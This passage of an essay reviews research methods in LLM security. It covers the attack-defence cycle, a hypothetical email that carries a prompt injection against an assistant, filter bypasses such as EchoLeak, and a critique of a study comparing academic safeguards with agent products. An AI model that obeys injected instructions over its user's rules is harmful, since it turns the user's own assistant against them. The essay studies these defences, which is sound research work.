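That conclusion is too strong, because Cooper and colleagues showed that a model may be very unlikely to reproduce a passage it has memorised. Evertz and colleagues also searched the web archives listed in the 2020 paper on GPT-3, but that search can't establish what newer models were trained on. A more reliable precaution, which they also recommend, is to use test data written after the model's training ended.

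They also measured how much of a function the models could process. Eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities used at least one model limited to 512 tokens. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than that, so the model may never receive the lines that contain the flaw.

In the last experiment, they trained a small coding model on examples, had it write new ones, trained the next model on those, and continued for ten generations. The output became steadily less predictable to the original model. This illustrates a risk, but few researchers would train only on the previous model's output, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much this pitfall affected the ten papers that had it.

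### Why attacks and defences date quickly

In the report by Günnemann and colleagues, the benchmarks group at Dagstuhl describes a familiar sequence. Researchers set up a test, someone finds an attack, and someone else proposes a defence. A new attack then exploits how that defence works, or a critic shows that the original evaluation was flawed. Sometimes researchers also realise that the test had little to do with real systems, and they have to start again with a new one.

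This cycle is older than LLMs, and several of the studies the group cites for it concern defences for image classifiers. The group argues that LLMs have made the cycle faster and its results harder to reproduce than in other areas of computer security, because an LLM may now be the target, part of the attack, part of the defence and the judge of whether the attack worked. Each may respond differently to the same prompt on another day, and a researcher can usually replace any of them with a newer model in minutes.

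Suppose a researcher finds that emails like Bob's fool Alice's assistant in 30% of attempts, and that a new defence reduces this to 5%. A year later, another researcher runs the same emails against the assistant's new model and gets 2% without any defence. The new model may be better at ignoring instructions in emails. Or its developer may have trained it on those emails, which had been public for a year, and reworded versions would still fool it. If an LLM judges whether each attempt succeeded, a change of judge could also explain part of the difference. Without the old models, the second researcher can't easily tell these explanations apart.

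The group also thinks that many tests are too simple, and that some published attacks succeed too rarely to matter. Its members looked informally at existing benchmarks and found that many test cases succeeded or failed together. A benchmark with hundreds of cases may therefore contain much less information than its size suggests, and a well-chosen sample could give similar results.

Their recommendations include shared software that lets anyone add an attack or a defence, and tests that keep changing so that developers can't train on them. But changing a test makes its scores harder to compare from year to year. Adaptive attacks also make results hard to compare. An attack designed against one defence is the fairest test of that defence, but it may not work at all on another, so two success rates can come from attacks of very different strength. The group acknowledges this problem but doesn't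 solve it.

### A young field or a changing object?

Some of these faults probably come from inexperience. Researchers can record the model's version, check a sample of an LLM judge's decisions and state how much an attacker spent, and reviewers can require all three. Inexperience will no longer be a good excuse if researchers still identify a model only as "GPT-4" in papers from 2027.

Other faults come from the object of study. Recording a model's exact version is of little use once the provider has withdrawn that version. Researchers can avoid this by working with open-weight models, since anyone can keep a copy and repeat the experiment years later. But they then face another of the nine pitfalls, because results from a small open model may not hold for the commercial models that most companies use. Time alone won't remove this trade-off between repeatability and relevance, though providers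 could ease it by keeping old versions available to researchers.

As language models change, findings about how they fail can stay valid longer than measurements of how often they fail. When Churilov repeated the study of invented package names, the percentages had changed, but the models still invented names that an attacker could register. Similarly, researchers have demonstrated indirect prompt injection on successive generations of assistants since 2023.

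Giovanni Cherubin's point about the lack of a theory also matters here, because with a good theory of why a defence works, researchers could predict whether it would survive a change of model. Without one, they have to rerun the tests. The organisers of NeurIPS's workshop on the foundations of language model security appear to agree, since they want researchers to move from the "cat-and-mouse game" of attacks and defences to explaining why the vulnerabilities arise.

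### Do companies use what researchers study?

A field can have sound methods and still work on solutions that nobody adopts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 59 academic papers with 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They conclude that products lack the safeguards academics study most, and that companies rely on others that academics neglect.

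They sort the safeguards into five kinds. In Alice's case, the company could write rules for the assistant (policy specification), have it ask her before it sends a message (runtime approval), or limit the folders it can open (scope configuration). The company could also mark Bob's email and anything derived from it as untrusted (trust labelling), or have the software compare each action with Alice's original request without involving her again (intent anchoring).

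| Safeguard | Papers | Products, out of 21 | Plugins, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specification | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labelling | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Runtime approval | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Intent anchoring | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scope configuration | 4 | 16 | 6 |

These numbers contradict the conclusion. Policy specification is the safeguard with the most papers, and two thirds of the products have it. Intent anchoring, which Wang and colleagues describe as one of the two most heavily studied, has as many papers as runtime approval. The table does show that two kinds of safeguard, with 13 entries between them, had not reached any of the products.

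#### How the selection affects the result

The five categories contain only 35 entries, covering about 30 different papers because some appear more than once. It is unclear what the other half of the 59 papers contributed to the comparison.

A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues left out purely automated defences, so their sample can't be used to test their claim that academic researchers mostly pursue full automation. It also can't show whether companies use automated defences. Microsoft, for instance, had a filter for injected prompts in Copilot, which EchoLeak got past.

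They do not apply the rule consistently either. They include intent anchoring although, by their own account, the user takes no security action and may not know that the check exists. But they exclude the data labels that Salesforce uses inside its platform, because users cannot see them. If they had included these labels too, trust labelling might have had at least one product.

The evidence about products comes from public documents, such as manuals, engineering blogs and incident reports. These documents are more reliable for approval prompts, which every user sees, than for checks that run in the background. A company might also avoid describing a background check so that attackers find it harder to bypass. The zero for intent anchoring therefore means that no company had announced it in those documents.

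#### Other reasons for the gap

Wang and colleagues treat the products as a natural experiment. They argue that since 21 separate teams all kept people involved, the teams must have learned from experience that human decisions are more reliable. But a company may also add an approval prompt because it is familiar and easy to add, or because it shifts responsibility to the user. Many of the academic systems are also recent. CaMeL, which Wang and colleagues count under trust labelling, appeared in 2025, so companies had had about a year to adopt it.

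CaMeL also makes agents much less useful, as the *AutoDojo* tests showed. Wang and colleagues find that the effort of labelling doesn't explain why users haven't adopted it, since they haven't adopted the less demanding versions either. The drop in completed tasks seems a more likely reason.

They criticize companies' existing safeguards more than their argument from experience would suggest. A single programming job can produce dozens of requests for approval, and people soon stop reading them. Many products let users choose "always allow", so the agent's permissions grow with each click and are rarely narrowed again. An experimental system called RTBAS asks for approval only when an action looks risky. It stopped every targeted attack in its developers' tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted that approach.

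The best evidence of a mismatch between research and products is how policies are written. None of the 13 papers on policies assumes that ordinary users will write the rules in free text, and most propose formal rules that separate software enforces. Several products, including Claude Code and Cursor, let users write rules in plain English. These rules go into the model's prompt, and the model is supposed to follow them. An injected instruction can override them, so the users least able to write formal rules get the weakest protection.
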